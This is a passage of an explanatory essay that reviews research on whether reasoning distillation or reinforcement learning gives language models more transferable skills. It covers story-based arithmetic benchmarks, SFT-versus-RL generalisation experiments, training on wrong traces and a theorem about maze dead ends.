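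With architecture ruled out, the 16-point gap between R1 and V3 could come from distillation, but it could also come from the long chain of thought that R1 writes before answering and V3 doesn't. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 27 points higher on AIME 2024 with thinking than without it, using identical weights, so thinking alone could account for a gap of that size. Marjanović and colleagues point out that R1's reasoning chains also add to the text that the model has to keep track of. R1's advantage on the stories suggests that thinking helps more than the extra text hurts.

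### Whether V3 wrote out its working

Banning chain-of-thought prompting makes little difference to reasoning models, which reason at length anyway. Without such a prompt, a chat model might answer with just a number, or it might write a few lines of working because the question looks like mathematics.

The difference matters because each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and a calculation that depends on an earlier result has to happen in a later layer or at a later token. A model that must answer at once has to fit the whole chain of dependent operations into its layers. If a model can first write "the winter store is 3", the 3 becomes part of its input, and the next operation can start from there. On a deeply nested problem, writing down intermediate results can decide whether a model succeeds.

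The bare scores suggest something like this was happening. V3 and GPT-4.1 are both capable chat models, and it is hard to believe that only one of them can pick the largest of five digits. The 55-point gap is easier to understand if V3 wrote out its steps and GPT-4.1 usually didn't. V3 was trained on solutions from expert models that used R1's habits unprompted, so it would plausibly show its working without being asked.

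Suppose V3 worked through the bare expressions line by line but answered the stories with just a number. Its 68.6-point drop would then combine the effect of the story with the effect of not writing out the steps. If GPT-4.1 answered both versions directly, its 6.4-point drop would better isolate the story's effect on a chat model, although a model that scores low on the bare expressions can't drop far.

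If V3 can work through nested arithmetic but doesn't do so when the problem is a story, its skill is still brittle, because only a narrow range of prompts triggers it. A user who gives it a long report to analyse will still get the wrong answer. But this problem is different from being unable to follow the story, and much easier to fix. Adding a sentence to the prompt that asks V3 to write down each quantity as it comes up might recover a good part of the loss.

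There is some evidence that it would. In *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) found long-text models that were nearly perfect on standard retrieval tests but failed some other basic ones. The models could solve these too when prompts led them through enough reasoning steps. Yu and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for treating long-text problems as questions to answer directly, and the same objection applies to how VLO treats chat models.

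This explanation doesn't fully account for R1's results. R1 could write at any length about each story and still got 59% of them wrong. Some of the difficulty must lie in reading the story correctly, and more writing doesn't remove it.

### What else changes between the two versions

Turning a bare expression into a VLO story changes several things at once. It adds thousands of tokens, most of them irrelevant, and the model has to infer the operations from events. It also removes the brackets, which make a ListOps problem solvable by marking exactly which numbers belong to which operation. Without them, the model faces a different task from the one it solved with 93.7% accuracy.

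Testing the changes one at a time would show which of them lowers V3's accuracy. One test could use a short word problem with no irrelevant sentences, like the honey story without the rain and the flooded road. Another might keep the bare expression intact but place it in 10,000 tokens of unrelated narrative. If V3 solved the expression in the long narrative but failed the short word problem, its weakness would be in translating prose into operations. If it solved the word problem but failed the expression, that would point to distraction. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-Infinite*, had already built arithmetic stories that let them vary noise separately from difficulty, and the models they tested lost accuracy to varying degrees as the noise grew.

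V3 can also collapse without any story. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025) tested it on exercises with data structures, the standard ways in which programs organise information. Accuracy is the average of three runs:

| Exercise | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit every item in a search tree (pre-order) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an item from an array | 100% | 100% | 100% |
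| Series of operations on a cache | 94% | 77% | 76% |
| Series of operations on a queue | 84% | 38% | 7% |
| Series of operations on a stack | 70% | 49% | 4% |
| Series of operations on a priority queue | 53% | 6% | 0% |

A stack is a list in which the last item added is the first removed. Each operation is simple and the rules are explicit, yet V3's accuracy fell from 70% to 4% as the exercises got longer. It did perfectly on tasks that need only one pass through a structure, but badly on most tasks where it had to keep updating one.

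A VLO story also requires a model to keep track of results while it reads, so some of V3's trouble there may be a general weakness at following a changing state over many steps. This counts against the idea that V3 struggles with narrative in particular, but it also means V3 is less consistent on formal problems than its ListOps score suggests. The exercises don't compare V3 with an undistilled version either, so they can't show what causes the inconsistency.

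The stories may contain mistakes. A language model wrote them, and it could have left out a quantity, described an operation ambiguously or included a number that a careful reader would count. Such mistakes would limit how well any model can score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.3%, so, lucky guesses aside, at least that share of the stories leads to the intended answer. The highest achievable score could be anywhere from 55.3% to 100%.

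If 30% of the stories were faulty and no model matched the answer key on those, V3 would have solved 36% of the sound ones and R1 59%. V3 would still be last, because the faults affect every model, but all the drops in the table would be smaller. Giving a few dozen stories to patient human readers would settle much of this. If they agreed with the answer key nearly every time, that would show the stories are fair, and if several of them agreed on a different answer to a story, the key for that story would probably be wrong.

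### The missing comparison

Pan and Williams attribute V3's result to distillation, but they did not test a version of V3 without it. V3 differs from the other nine models in pre-training data, size and much of its post-training, and any of these could explain its last-place result. They tested V3-0324, a later checkpoint than the V3 in the December 2024 report, so the published account of how V3 learned from R1 may not fully describe it.

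What the argument needs is a difference between two drops. Let B be a model's score on bare expressions and S its score on stories, with one pair of scores for V3 as it is and another for the same model trained without R1's data:

$$D = (B_{\text{distilled}} - S_{\text{distilled}}) - (B_{\text{undistilled}} - S_{\text{undistilled}})$$

For V3-0324 the first bracket is 68.6 points. The second is unknown, so D is unknown too. Rearranging the terms gives a more intuitive reading of the same quantity:

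$$D = (B_{\text{distilled}} - B_{\text{undistilled}}) - (S_{\text{distilled}} - S_{\text{undistilled}})$$

D is the number of points distillation added on bare expressions minus the number it added on stories. If it helped equally with both, D is zero.

Three invented sets of scores for an undistilled V3, all compatible with the published results, show how much depends on the unknown bracket.

| Undistilled V3, bare | Undistilled V3, stories | Effect of distillation on bare | Effect on stories | D |
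|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | +43.7 | +3.1 | 40.6 |
| 92% | 24% | +1.7 | +1.1 | 0.6 |
| 92% | 45% | +1.7 | −19.9 | 21.6 |

In the first case, Pan and Williams are right, and distillation gave V3 a large skill that hardly carries over to stories. In the second, distillation barely changed either score, and V3 was good at ListOps and bad at stories for other reasons. In the third, distillation damaged an ability that V3 already had, which is worse than what they propose. D is large in both the first and third cases, so the separate effects matter as well as the difference between them.

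Like any comparison in percentage points, the formula can mislead when scores are close to 0% or 100%. A model that already solves 92% of the bare expressions can gain at most 8 points on them, so D can be near zero or negative even if the training transfers badly. Testers could avoid this by choosing expressions hard enough that neither version of the model scores close to 100%, and stories short enough that neither scores close to zero. They should also apply the same rule to both versions about writing out their working, or D will partly reflect that difference.

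A sample of 1,000 problems for each of the four scores would be enough. The standard error of D would then be at most about 3 points, so a value of 40 would be unmistakable and even 10 would be hard to dismiss. Training the undistilled V3 would be expensive, so DeepSeek could begin with the two versions of V2.5 from its own distillation experiment, which are close to the pair the formula requires.

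Outsiders could run VLO on two smaller public models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the OpenThinker student trained from it. The results would give a value of D for a student that learned from long traces. That value wouldn't transfer directly to V3, which learned from shortened solutions, and a 7-billion-parameter model would probably need much shorter stories to score above chance.

No one seems to have independently replicated the VLO results or published scores for newer models, so the available scores are for systems from the first half of 2025. Running DeepSeek-V3.1 on the same stories with thinking on and off would show how much of the 16-point gap between R1 and V3 comes from writing at length.

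## The view that imitation narrows a model: comparisons with reinforcement learning

Pan and Williams had no undistilled version of V3 for comparison. Other researchers avoid this problem by training two copies of one model, one to imitate given answers and the other by RL, and testing both on something unfamiliar. The imitating copy usually does worse.

A plausible reason is that SFT pushes the student towards the teacher's phrasing and layout as well as its reasoning, and changes weights that the student also uses for all its other tasks. RL reinforces text that the student already writes some of the time, so it should do less damage on other tasks. If this is right, a distilled student should apply the teacher's method even where it no longer fits, and should also get worse at tasks unrelated to its training.

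### New rules after training

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of two tasks after training. In their card game, GeneralPoints, the model receives four cards and has to combine their values to make 24, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand contains at least one of them and the prompt states the new rule.

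In an invented example, a model must make 24 from the hand K, 6, 5, 3. The training rule counts the king as 10, so 10 + 6 + 5 + 3 works. The test rule counts it as 13, so the same sum gives 27, and the model needs a different solution, such as (13 − 5) × (6 − 3).

In the other task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through a city. It turns by compass direction, such as "north", in training, but has to use relative directions, such as "slightly left", in the test. Both tasks have a text version and a version with images.

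Chu and colleagues started from an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and gave it some SFT so that it would answer in the required format. They then continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation. These are the scores under the changed rules:

| Task | Before the split | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
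| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation scores count individual steps, and the card scores count hands solved within the allowed attempts. In text navigation, SFT destroyed an ability the model already had. RL's gains in the card game are much less impressive, because the model still failed on 85% of the hands.

Changing the images instead of the rules gave a similar pattern. When models trained on black cards were tested on red ones, RL raised accuracy from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. In navigation through new cities, RL raised the score from 16.7% to 77.8%, and SFT lowered it to 11.1%. That test has only 18 routes, so the scores correspond to 3, 14 and 2 routes. RL's improvement is still large, but SFT's decline is a single route.

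However, this experiment is a poor model of reasoning distillation. The SFT examples paired each prompt with an expert's finished answer, which in the card game lists the four values and an equation. They contained no long reasoning trace, so the student never saw how to search for the equation. The RL model could propose an equation, learn that it was wrong and try again, which seems to have helped. With the same computation, RL improved the score under the new card rule by 5.99 points when the model had ten checking steps, but by only 0.48 points when it had one.

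Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that included earlier errors and the checker's messages, and the student still did worse under the new rule. But a record of failed attempts is much less informative than a trace that explains why an attempt failed and what to try next.

RL also depended on SFT in these experiments. Applying RL directly to the original Llama model failed in every run because the model wrote long, rambling answers that earned no useful reward. RL couldn't fix a model that had already overfitted during SFT, either.

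### Training on mathematics and testing on everything else

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested something much closer to reasoning distillation. They collected 47,000 mathematics problems and trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model without chat training. One copy learned from the long traces of a larger Qwen3 model, and another from the same teacher's direct answers with thinking switched off. Rejection sampling removed wrong solutions from both sets. The third copy was trained with RL, using a reward for correct final answers.

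| Benchmark | Starting model | SFT, long traces | SFT, direct answers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 16.0% | 55.7% |
| MATH-500 | 60.4% | 85.0% | 77.2% | 87.8% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9% | 25.0% | 22.7% | 33.8% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 23.5% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
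| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 35.0% | 40.2% |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 5.3% | 28.2% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 66.1% | 74.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 40.7% |

The student that learned from long traces nearly matched the RL model on AIME and GPQA. It gained 13.3 points on graduate science questions after training only on mathematics, so SFT produced some cross-domain transfer. But it scored below the starting model on code and healthcare exams, and its scores collapsed on the last four tests, which need little reasoning.

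The student trained on direct answers kept its common sense about time but still lost 28 points on following instructions. DeepSeek-V3 also learned from shortened solutions, but its training included a large amount of general data that could have protected it.

Some of the scores are too low to reflect lost knowledge. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A student that scores 2.3% probably rarely answers in a format the scoring program accepts.

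Huan and colleagues' own examples suggest the same. They asked the models to write a resignation email with the title in double angle brackets. The long-trace student's response was full of words such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a mathematics trace, not an email.

Such damage may be fairly easy to undo. The LessWrong post *Why does off model SFT degrade capabilities* describes students that got worse at mathematics after training on another model's answers to ordinary chat questions. A little further training on unrelated data in the student's original style recovered most of the loss, which suggests that much of the ability was still present but unused.

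### Measuring transfer

To compare models with different starting points, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. For each group of benchmarks, such as mathematics or non-reasoning tasks, they take the average relative gain over the starting model:

$$G_g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b\in g}\left(\frac{t_b}{u_b}-1\right)$$

Here n is the number of benchmarks in group g. For each benchmark b, t is the trained model's score and u is the starting model's. The index divides this gain by the gain on mathematics:

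$$\mathrm{TI}_g=100\times\frac{G_g}{G_{\text{math}}}$$

For example, the RL model's scores rose by an average of 176% on mathematics and 52% on the non-reasoning tasks. Its index for non-reasoning tasks is therefore about 29. The long-trace student's index is −41, which is negative because it got worse at those tasks.

The index divides by the starting score, so a benchmark with a low starting score can show a very large relative gain and dominate its group. All three trained models improved more than fivefold on ACPBench, where the starting model scored 10.7%, worse than guessing among four options. Much of that improvement may just come from learning to answer multiple-choice questions in the right format.

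The paper lists an index for other reasoning tasks of 68.6 for the long-trace student and 79.6 for the RL model, but applying the formula to the published scores gives about 86 and 84. Without ACPBench, the figures would be about 0 and 15. RL's advantage on other reasoning tasks therefore depends heavily on one benchmark, while its advantage on non-reasoning tasks appears on all four non-reasoning benchmarks.

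The index also exaggerates losses in models that improved little at mathematics, because it divides by the gain on mathematics. The direct-answer student, whose gain was small, has an index of −250 for non-reasoning tasks, six times as bad as the long-trace student's, even though it lost less on those tasks.

Huan and colleagues also surveyed more than 20 released models. This is a selection of the results:

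| Model | Training | Index, other reasoning | Index, non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT | 33.4 | −3.1 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | SFT | 24.6 | −34.6 |
| s1.1-7B | SFT | −25.3 | −166.3 |
| s1.1-32B | SFT | 13.4 | −36.8 |
| General-Reasoner-14B | SFT | 147.7 | −56.6 |
| General-Reasoner-14B | RL | 262.9 | 38.9 |
| SimpleRL-7B | RL | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| DAPO-32B | RL | 15.8 | −6.8 |

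Among the 15 models with published values, all nine SFT models got worse on non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six RL models got better. The division is much less clear on other reasoning tasks, where eight of the nine SFT models improved and OpenThinker2-7B has a higher index than SimpleRL-7B.

The survey doesn't compare SFT and RL fairly, because seven of the nine SFT models started as chat models that already followed instructions well and so had more to lose, while all the RL models started without chat training. The two General-Reasoner models avoid this problem because they share a starting model and a set of questions, and the RL version still did much better. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost very little, perhaps because a quarter of its training examples were general ones.

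### Changes inside the model

Huan and colleagues then looked for a cause in the models' internal activity. At each layer, a language model represents its input as a list of numbers. The researchers reduced these lists to their two main directions of variation, averaged the results over the layers and measured how far the average moved during training, which they call representation drift.

| Training | Drift, mathematics | Drift, other reasoning | Drift, non-reasoning |
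|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, direct answers | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| SFT, long traces | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

The RL model drifted least in every group, but drift doesn't explain the drop in scores very well. On non-reasoning tasks, the long-trace student drifted about as far as the RL model, yet it lost more than half its average score while the RL model improved. The direct-answer student drifted three times as far, but its score fell less.

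SFT also changed the models' output more than RL did. The researchers checked how highly the starting model would have ranked each token a trained model wrote. The average shift was about one place for the RL model and more than ten for the direct-answer student. On the instruction-following test, KL divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for the direct-answer student.

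On a riddle about the weights of imaginary creatures, 15 tokens changed rank in the RL model's answer, compared with 390 in the long-trace student's answer. Longer answers contain more tokens that can change rank, so the raw counts overstate the difference.

The training settings might account for some of the drift. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was 50 times higher for SFT than for RL. SFT also ran for only one and a half passes over the data, and *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that scores on other subjects can fall early in training and recover later. The RL model made 16 attempts at each problem, so it may also have learned from many more correct solutions. According to *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, SFT generalises much better when it is given as many correct solutions as RL.

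Huan and colleagues' 2025 paper attributes the better transfer to RL, but RL differs from SFT in several ways at once. A 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* adds more detailed experiments and concludes that on-policy text is the key factor, whether the training signal comes from RL or supervised learning. If so, a student could learn without much damage from examples it wrote itself.

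This seems to conflict with Piskorz and colleagues' finding that training on student-written and teacher-written text gave almost the same accuracy on three reasoning tasks. But their experiments mostly measured how well a student learned the task it trained on. Student-written text could make little difference to that and still help the student keep its other abilities, because it is closer to what the student would already write.

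### Uneven skills

A single score can't show which part of a student's reasoning has changed, so *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses separate tests for five skills: calculation, listing every possible case, simulating a process step by step, recalling facts, and finding errors. In a simulation problem, the model might have to work out how far an object cools in half an hour. In an error-finding problem, it has to find and fix a deliberate mistake in a solution.

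The SFT models often did very well at finding errors or calculating but did worse than the starting model at simulation and at listing cases. The RL models' skills were more even. Both kinds of training changed a similar share of the weights, so that share doesn't explain the difference.

A student like this might do badly on the box problem with 6 and 9 eggs, where the natural method is to list the combinations.

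The distilled models' strength at finding errors may partly reflect style, because the scoring requires an explicit self-check as well as a correct answer, and models trained on long traces constantly write "wait" and "let me recheck". The study is not independent support for Huan and colleagues, since it follows their training setup and Huan is one of its researchers. It is less favourable to RL in one respect, because neither method transferred much from mathematics to non-reasoning tasks.

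### Reflection without a purpose

*Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes small distilled models that copy the outward form of reflection without its logic, and calls this "formalistic long-time thinking". In one example, a distilled model asked to translate a Chinese customer-service greeting into English soon produces a good translation, "Hello, I'm happy to help you. How can I assist you?" But then it writes "Wait", considers another version, writes "Alternatively", and never gives a final answer.

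Unlike the egg trace, the translation had no error to find. The student had learned that traces include reconsideration, but not when to stop reconsidering.

*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It separates the ability to generate a solution from the ability to decide whether to keep it, and argues mathematically that RL gives both a balanced training signal, while SFT does not. In its arithmetic experiments, RL generalised better mainly because the models were better at deciding whether to keep their own solutions.

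Yin and colleagues trained models on pairs of good and bad solutions, a method called preference optimisation, and varied the length of the solutions. Using short solutions cut the share of ineffective outputs from 32.3% to 1.9% on Chinese instructions and from 28.4% to 16.2% on the MATH benchmark, but raised it from 51.7% to 60.0% on AIME, the hardest test. In preliminary experiments, they saw no such effect of length during SFT. Long examples can therefore teach a model to ramble, but these results don't show that imitation is the cause.

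### RL-trained models fail on new problems too

All these comparisons use RL as the standard for good generalisation. That standard may not be very high, because R1, which learned mainly through RL, also did badly on Pan and Williams's stories.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found that ordinary benchmarks can hide this weakness. They used RL to train one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the training problems of MATH and another on the test problems. On the test, the first copy scored 74.8% and the second 74.4%. If training on the test problems makes no difference, a good score on unseen problems of the same kind is weak evidence of how far the skill extends.

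They then used RL to train a model on a deliberately narrow set of 2,000 closely related mathematics problems, chosen with a program that places similar texts close together. They tested it on five sets of 80 problems at increasing distances from the training data. From the nearest set to the farthest, its accuracy changed by +17.5, +0.75, 0, −1.25 and −2.5 points compared with the untrained model. The loss on the farthest set amounts to two problems and could easily be chance. But the large gain on the nearest set had almost vanished by the second, even though all five sets were mathematics.

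The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. Chen and colleagues trained five models, each on a single difficulty level. Models trained on hard problems did well on easy ones, but models trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones. All five had nearly the same average score, so the average alone would have hidden this difference.

The SFT models in this study did much worse, but they are weak examples of distillation. Fine-tuning on a teacher's worked solutions lowered MATH accuracy from 68.8% to 42.0%, whereas OpenThinker, which started from the same model, gained 11 points on MATH-500 in Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-tests. SFT can evidently make a model much worse or much better at mathematics, so a comparison with RL depends a lot on which kind of SFT the researchers used.

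Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, looked at how an RL-trained model reasons when it fails. Their problems give the model the code of a function that changes a string of digits, together with an output, and ask for several inputs that would produce it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 30. A model could work backwards from the output, which Pang and Wang call derivation. The first digit must be 3 or 8 and the second 0 or 5, so the possible inputs are 30, 35, 80 and 85. A model could also try 00, 01, 02 and so on, which they call enumeration, but this soon becomes impractical as the strings get longer.

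A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained by RL on 18 functions with outputs of four to six digits, and it had to find two solutions. On six new functions of the same kind, it scored about 90% and used derivation 85% of the time. It still scored above 80% when it had to find three to six solutions. But accuracy fell to 6% on functions whose input and output differ in length.

On the three harder test sets, the model used derivation less than half the time and otherwise fell back on enumeration. Most of its failures were loops in which it listed digits until it ran out of tokens, so harder calculations were not the only problem. It had learned a good method through its own attempts, as proponents of on-policy training recommend, but often abandoned it when the problems changed.

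Pang and Wang greatly reduced the failure by adding functions for which every output has exactly one input. For instance, if a function adds 1 to each digit and turns 9 into 0, the output 30 can only come from 29, so working backwards leads straight to the answer. A model trained on equal numbers of both kinds of problem used derivation almost twice as often on the changed problems and was much more accurate on them, while its accuracy on the familiar kind stayed about the same. Both models learned by RL from their own text, so the difference came from the problems they were trained on.

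## The view that a reusable way of reasoning is passed on

Other researchers think a teacher's traces mainly teach a student how to organise its work, and that the student can then apply this to whatever it already knows. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, students learned from traces with wrong solutions and from only a few hundred problems, neither of which should work well if students mostly memorise solutions.

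### Training on wrong answers

Developers normally discard traces that end in a wrong answer. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, kept them. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights attempted each of 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times, which produced 22,222 correct attempts and 25,778 wrong ones. The researchers then trained one copy of each student on only the correct attempts and another on only the wrong ones. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

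| Student | Before training | Correct traces only | Wrong traces only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Across all four students and two versions of the loss, training on wrong traces gave 97.7% of the accuracy that training on correct ones did. That figure slightly overstates the effect of the wrong traces, because it includes accuracy the students had before training. The wrong traces gave 94.7% of the gain that the correct ones did, which is still remarkably high.

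The students didn't memorise the wrong answers, either. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13% of its training problems before training, 34.6% after training on wrong solutions, and 36.4% after training on correct ones. If it had copied whole solutions, training on wrong ones would have lowered its score.

However, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of these wrong traces are near misses. One problem asks for the product 8/4 × 12/8 × … × 2008/2004, which cancels to 502. The wrong trace cancels the terms correctly but starts one term too late and gets 503/2. In the egg problem, the equivalent would be a trace that misreads 40 eggs as 46 but then divides, checks and rounds up correctly. So the students can learn from sensible reasoning that contains slips, but this doesn't mean they could learn to reason from nonsense.

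The researchers' Behavioral Hypothesis holds that distillation works largely by teaching structured habits, such as breaking a problem down and following a chain of steps to the end, rather than facts. Two further experiments support it. In one, they kept the total number of attempts fixed and varied the number of problems, from 500 problems with 128 attempts each to 16,000 problems with four. Average accuracy barely changed. In the other, they trained two larger students only on problems that each could already solve at least seven times out of eight. Only 444 problems qualified for the student with 8 billion weights and 643 for the one with 14 billion, yet the gains were close to those from 3,000 random problems. The students could already find these answers, so learning new answers can't explain much of the improvement.

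The best evidence for transfer in this study comes from science traces. After training on science questions alone, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 44.6% on mathematics, up from 19.1% and slightly above the 42.8% it reached after training on mathematics.

A general way of working would produce this result, but so would simply learning to write orderly answers. Most of these students were base models without chat training, which often ramble or fail to state an answer clearly, and almost any set of orderly solutions might fix that. In another of the study's experiments, short worked solutions averaging 426 tokens raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 37.4%, while traces averaging about 9,000 tokens raised it to 45.6%. Short solutions can therefore supply roughly 70% of the largest gain. The long traces mattered much more on AIME 2024, where the model scored 24.4% with them and 8.8% with the short solutions.

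Those figures use whichever loss suited each dataset. With the standard loss, −log p, the gradient for a token with probability 0.01 is 100 times as large as with an alternative, −p. Training with −p worked far better on the short solutions, where the standard loss reached only 22.8% accuracy, but it cut accuracy on the long traces from 45.6% to 40.5%. Yu and colleagues suggest that unlikely tokens are mostly noise in a short solution, whereas in a long trace they include the points where the reasoning changes direction. A student that doesn't learn those tokens misses much of what a long trace can teach.

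### Results from a teacher with thinking off

The teacher's thinking mode was off in the main comparison of right and wrong traces and in the tests with 500 problems and with solvable problems. Its traces averaged 1,337 tokens. With thinking on, they averaged 9,062 tokens and contained far more words like "wait" and "alternatively".

The main results therefore say less about R1-Distill, which learned from much longer traces, than about DeepSeek-V3's recipe of shortened solutions.

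Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison of right and wrong answers with thinking turned on. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 46.5% with correct traces and 44.4% with wrong ones, so correctness still mattered little for long traces. They didn't repeat the tests with few problems or solvable problems, so it remains open whether 500 problems would be enough to teach a long chain of thought.

### 920 examples against reinforcement learning

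An earlier study suggests that a small number of long traces can be enough, at least for a larger student. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and one R1 trace for each. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on all the traces, including the roughly 15% with wrong answers. They compared the result with three zero-RL models, which other groups had trained from the same base model by RL alone, using between 8,000 and 57,000 problems each.

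| Test | Base model | SimpleRL | ORZ | DAPO | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8% | 27.3% | 41.9% | 50.6% | 61.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3% | 10.2% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 50.0% |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 1.9% | 5.4% | 20.9% | 13.8% | 34.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 34.9% | 48.4% | 57.7% | 48.7% | 60.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 52.3% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 75.1% |

The distilled model scored highest on every test. Its lead over ORZ on GPQA Diamond could easily be chance, because that test has only 198 questions. Its lead on MMLU-Pro is solid, because that test has about 12,000. Those questions cover law and psychology as well as mathematics and physics, so training on traces about old competition problems evidently helped well beyond competitions.

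RL can also make a model narrow, even without a teacher to imitate. DAPO scored 68.0% on MATH-500, slightly below the base model's 70.1%. Its training problems all had whole-number answers, and in one case it worked out a fraction but gave a whole number as its final answer. On a multiple-choice astronomy question, it correctly chose C and then finished with "3".

This result seems to conflict with Huan and colleagues' experiment, in which the RL copy of a model matched or beat the distilled copy on most tests. But the 920 traces came from R1, a far larger model trained with an enormous amount of RL, while the zero-RL models had to learn everything from their own attempts. The comparison shows that R1 is a very good source of training data, but it doesn't settle whether imitation is the better way to learn. Hu and colleagues also ran tests only on mathematics and exam questions. Huan and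 colleagues' distilled copy did worst at following instructions and answering questions about a passage, and the model trained on the 920 traces might have the same weakness.

### Can counting words reveal flexible reasoning?

Hu and colleagues attribute their distilled model's success to "flexible reasoning". They found that the words "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" were common in its answers, as in R1's, but almost absent from DAPO's. They also had GPT-4o count the passages where a model tried another approach or questioned its own work. The distilled model averaged 15.5 of these per answer on AIME 2024, far more than the zero-RL models.

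Long answers have more room for such passages. On AIME 2024, the distilled model wrote about 14,000 tokens per answer and produced about 1.1 such passages per thousand tokens. On the much easier MATH-500, it produced 2.7 per thousand. If it changed its approach because it was stuck, one might expect a higher rate on the harder problems. GPT-4o may miss more of these passages in long answers, but the totals certainly can't be taken at face value.

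Models can also reason better without using reflection words more often. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, studied a model with 1.5 billion weights before and after RL. After RL, its answers were no longer than before and contained fewer reflection words, but they were much better training material. Training the original model on its own correct answers raised its MATH-500 score from 62.6% to 63.4%, while training it on the RL version's correct answers raised the score to 74.2%. Conversely, Yin and colleagues had found that small distilled models wrote "wait" over and over with nothing to correct.

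Hu and colleagues ran a better test by blocking their model from writing "wait", "perhaps", "alternatively" and similar words. Its score fell from 61.2% to 50.3% on AIME 2024 and from 93.8% to 91.7% on MATH-500. However, the banned list also included "but" and "me", which are hard to avoid in ordinary English. Banning equally common words unrelated to reflection would show how much of the drop comes from disrupting the model's writing.

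The model's behavior under the ban is more informative than its score. In one answer it switched to Chinese to write that its method might take too long and that there might be a better one. GPT-4o still counted 4.4 changes of approach per answer on AIME 2024, down from 7.9. A student that had learned only the word "wait" would have had no substitute for it, so this one had learned more than vocabulary. Judging whether its changes of approach were good ones would require checking how often they led from a wrong line of reasoning to a right one.

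The version published in 2026, *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, has a more modest title and describes the work as a case study, but still gives flexible reasoning as the explanation.

### A theorem about dead ends

A student can copy only habits that appear in its training data. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove a similar result for a simple maze. W corridors lead off from a fork, and the target is at the end of one of them. Each corridor has K stages in a row, and each stage has L parallel paths between its two ends. The model chooses each step based only on the step it has just taken.

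The hard part is getting out of a wrong corridor. On the way back, the model repeatedly reaches a point where one path leads further back and L paths lead forward again. Before further training, it chooses at random, so at each such point it keeps retreating with probability 1/(L + 1).

SFT on the shortest correct routes teaches the model to keep going forward. Those routes never include a retreat, so the probability of retreating stays at 1/(L + 1), and every wrong choice sends the model all the way back to the dead end. RL rewards reaching the target and penalises long routes, which teaches the model to keep retreating once it has turned round. The expected number of steps to reach the target grows very differently:

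$$\text{SFT on shortest routes: } \Theta(WL^K) \qquad\qquad \text{RL: } \Theta(WK)$$

The symbol Θ means "grows in proportion to". In a simulation with 15 corridors, 15 stages and 5 parallel paths, the RL model needed about 900 steps. For the same maze, L^K alone is about 30 billion.

The distillation theorem shows that a fresh model can also reach the target in Θ(WK) steps if it learns by ordinary SFT from the RL model's complete traces. These traces include dead ends and the way out of them, so the loss now contains terms for retreating, and the student learns the teacher's choices at those points. This suggests one reason Chu and colleagues' SFT models, which learned mostly from finished answers, did so badly under new rules.

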